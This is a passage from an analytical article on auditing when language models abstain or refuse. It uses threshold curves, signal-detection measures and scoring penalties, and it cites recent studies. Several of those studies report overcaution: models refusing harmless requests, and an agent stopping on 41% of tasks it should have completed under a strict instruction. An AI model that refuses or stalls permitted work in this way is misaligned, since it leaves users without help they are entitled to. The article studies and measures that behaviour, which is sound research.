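How often a model abstains depends on its knowledge and the wording of the prompt as well as its threshold. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of its subjects correctly, and treats their breadth of knowledge as equal. But Llama gave wrong descriptions for 30% and Gemma for 59%, so Llama must have abstained on about 31% and Gemma on 3%. If Llama had answered instead of abstaining and got a quarter of those answers right, its accuracy would have been 47%. Llama may therefore know more than Gemma, have a higher threshold, or both, and finding out which would require forcing the models to answer.

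*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much the prompt's wording affects abstention. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point when the prompt included that line, and slightly reduced abstention when it didn't.

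Moon also checked individual questions. If the stated threshold doesn't alter a model's confidence, a model that follows the rule will never decline a question at a 50% threshold but answer it at 90%. Across five thresholds, the models' decisions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version.

A risk–coverage curve shows more than a single rate. To draw one, the auditor makes the model answer every question and ranks the answers by confidence. The auditor then plots the error rate among the answers above each confidence cut-off against the share of questions they cover. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) traces such a curve for scientific claims by moving a cut-off, without retraining the model.

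Moon's results include three points on such a curve. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability cleared the threshold. The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, averaged over all 12 versions.

| Threshold | Outside cut-off: answered | Of those, right | Own decisions: answered | Of those, right |
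|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

The outside cut-off moves along the curve, while the models' own decisions stay at nearly the same point.

On the curve, the threshold is the accuracy of the last answers added, not the average accuracy. Lowering the outside cut-off from 75% to 50% added 29 answers per hundred questions. About 19 of those were right, or roughly 65%, which lies between the two cut-offs, as expected. An auditor who looked only at the average accuracy of 71% would overestimate how strict the lower setting was.

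The conversion into probabilities needs to be fitted on questions like those it will be applied to. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from well-known subjects to obscure ones, the 75% cut-off allowed so many wrong answers that always abstaining would have scored better.

### Telling caution from discernment

For harmful requests, the auditor can't repeat an answer 20 times and count how often it causes harm. Auditors usually test the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones instead. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless requests it refuses. Both rise if the model becomes more cautious, but H can rise while F falls if the model gets better at telling the two kinds apart.

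Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates the two changes. It treats the model as if it gave every request a suspicion score and refused above some cut-off. If the scores in each set follow a normal distribution, with the same spread in both, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. The first measure, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A model with a lower c refuses more readily.

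Suppose safety training raises H from 95% to 99% and F from 20% to 40%. Then d′ rises from 2.49 to 2.58 and c falls from −0.40 to −1.04, so the model became much more cautious but hardly more discerning. With 200 requests in each set, the 95% interval for the change in c runs from about −0.96 to −0.31, so the model clearly became more cautious. The interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.56 to +0.74, so a test of this size couldn't rule out a real change in discernment.

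A rate of 0% or 100% would make z infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies it to models' predictions of their own refusals. The correction makes d′ depend on the size of the test. A model that refuses every harmful request and 10% of harmless ones gets a d′ of about 3.8 with 100 requests in each set and 4.6 with 1,000.

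*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied these measures to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness. As the prompts became more explicit, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Prompts that stressed refusal gave a c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed direct answers, and c was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. The kind of prompt also affected d′, but less and not consistently across models. These figures depend on an automated judge whose labels matched one human rater's on only 69% of 105 responses. The three newest models were tested on at most 30 requests per prompt.

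*AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a case close to the worked example. It tests whether AI agents that use software tools stop when a task is ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. With a strict instruction to check each task before acting, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped on 93% of the tasks where it should, up from 79%, but also on 41% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 19%. Its c fell from 0.01 to −0.65, while d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. For Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same instruction raised d′ as well. The instruction's wording reflected the benchmark's categories, so part of that gain may not carry over to other tasks.

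Both measures depend on the requests in the test. If the model with H = 95% and F = 20% were tested on easier harmless requests and refused only 5% of them, its d′ would be 3.29 and its c would be zero, even though the model was the same. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, addressed this with questions in which a fixed rule calculates the strength of the case for acting, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They fitted a curve to each model's answers and took its crossing point, as in the audit of factual questions. Most of the models were more reluctant to say "Yes" than the rule warranted. When the researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, the reluctance largely disappeared in four of 16 models. Those models had mainly preferred the word "No", which would have looked like caution in a yes-or-no audit.

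Dong and colleagues also showed that training can change a model's caution alone. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more likely to act, then trained the original model to imitate the adjusted copy. In four models, this moved the crossing point without a significant change in sensitivity, their counterpart of d′.

### The cost ratio inside a combined score

A score that combines right answers, errors and abstentions in one number gives each a weight, whether or not its designers chose the weights deliberately. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used explicit weights to test commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied collection of documents, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These weights set the threshold for answering at an 80% chance of being right. Of the 1,000 questions, 18 had no answer in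 the documents, and any answer to one of those counted as an error.

| System | Right | Abstained | Answered when documents had no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini gave the most right answers, but OpenAI's system scored highest. From these figures, Gemini would lead only if the penalty were below about 0.5, and CustomGPT.ai would overtake Gemini at a penalty of nearly 6. The scoring of the 18 questions adds a second penalty. Gemini gave 53 answers to them over three rounds and still lost four points for each of the 33 that were factually correct. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, whose own product finished third.

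Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark asks 6,000 factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which gives an error penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The "effective reliability" score in Wen and colleagues' survey uses the same penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that a model that abstained on everything would have come fourth of 36. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, with 36% right and about 31% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% right and about 22% wrong, so it would have scored higher than Opus at any penalty above about 2.1.

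Much better models now lead the revised benchmark, but their ranking still depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and Fable 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable would therefore lead if the penalty were less than about half a point. The page also lists a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, though a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

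Sometimes the penalty for a wrong answer is hard to see. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations 5%. If the two enter as plain percentages, the threshold depends on the model's other results. A model with 60% right, 10% wrong and 30% abstentions gains from answering one more question only if its answer is at least 65% likely to be right. For a model with 40% right, 20% wrong and 40% abstentions, the threshold is 54%.

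### How audits go wrong

An audit has to identify abstentions correctly. Without the added "I abstain" line, 12.7% of the replies in Moon's experiment abstained in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without saying so in that sentence. A program that looked for a declaration at the start found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. Terven and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring the exact reply "IDK", but such a rule may change how often a model abstains, as Moon's added line did. In trial runs, do Rosario and colleagues found that their abstention detector had been failing without warning, and that its fallback would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer.

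Partial refusals are even harder to measure. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the model says it won't help, even if it then helps, but doesn't count responses that change the subject without saying so. That definition suits a study of refusal statements, but an audit of partial answers must separately record what the user received. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that safety classifiers miss over-refusal because they label refusals as safe.

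Harmless test prompts often sound far more alarming than ordinary requests, and Llama 2 refused them far more often. If a model refuses 40% of a set of borderline prompts, and one real request in a thousand resembles those prompts, these refusals affect only 0.04% of real requests.

The share of harmful requests also differs. Gupta and Tanwisuth's full test has 850 requests, about 71% of them harmful. On that test, a model with H = 95% and F = 20% would be justified in 92% of its refusals. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, fewer than one in 200 of its refusals would be justified.

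We also need the base rate of harmful requests to work out from c how much worse a harmful answer must be than a needless refusal for the cut-off to be optimal. For this model, a suspicion score exactly at the cut-off is exp(c × d′) = 0.37 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, the cut-off is optimal for a developer who thinks a harmful answer is 2.7 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one in a hundred is harmful, the developer would have to think it about 270 times as bad.

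A filter outside the model can cause most of the apparent refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models. On the hard prompts from OR-Bench, the classifier caused 74% of the apparent over-refusal by Claude Opus 5, so most of it could not be attributed to the model's training. *AgentAbstain* excludes runs that end in a policy refusal from its rates for a similar reason.

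Finally, one prompt can affect the response to the next. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Harish Gupta gave four leading models 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or meaningless prompts and counted how often they answered anyway. When the prompts followed one another in a single conversation, only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a "refusal cascade" on the ambiguous ones. The cascade disappeared when Gupta gave each prompt its own session and repeated the test three times. The main finding, that the models usually answered when they should have asked or declined, did not change. An auditor who relied on the first analysis could have wrongly concluded that Haiku had an unusually strict threshold.

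### An audit that would test for granularity

To study factual errors, researchers could adapt the controlled experiment proposed for safety training. They would train copies of one model on the same biography questions, giving 1 point for a true claim, −1 for a false one and 0 for abstaining. They would again fix the KL anchor, the number of sampled responses and the stopping rule, and they would not divide advantages by their standard deviation, since that can erase the size of the penalty.

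One comparison would change only the unit of credit, giving each token either the total score or just the scores of its own claim and later ones. The optimal threshold is 50% in both cases, so a consistent gap between the trained models' thresholds would have to come from how training proceeded.

The other comparison would be between per-claim scoring and forfeit scoring, with every score applied to the whole response. Theory predicts that under forfeit scoring, the threshold for adding a claim should rise from 50% in an empty biography to 91% after nine true claims, while under per-claim scoring it should stay at 50%. Researchers could give each model biographies that already contain zero, one, four or nine true claims and record whether it adds the next fact. If the threshold didn't rise with the number of claims in models trained with forfeit scoring, those models would not have learned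 the forfeit rule, even if their biographies had become shorter.

The researchers would measure p for each fact before and after training by asking the model separate short questions and requiring it to answer. A model that loses knowledge in training should include fewer facts even if its threshold stays the same, and using only the original p would make this look like caution.

Researchers should also repeat the measurement under several prompt wordings. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to over 93%. A difference between training schemes that appears under only one wording would be weak evidence about the model's threshold in general.

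A safety version of the audit could compare c and d′ on pairs of requests that differ in one detail, like the paired tasks in *AgentAbstain*. Researchers could also avoid disputes over which requests are harmful by training models to refuse a harmless topic. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) did this with concepts such as "rivers" in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. The techniques they tested produced abstention rates above 80% on the chosen concepts, but the rates dropped by 19% on narrower concepts within them. In an audit using rivers, the refusal rate on rivers would give H, and the refusal rate on neighbouring topics such as lakes would give F.

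If thresholds vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points, five runs per scheme would give a 95% interval of about ±6 points for the difference between schemes, and eight runs about ±4. Researchers should decide how small a difference matters, and therefore how many runs they need, before training the first model.
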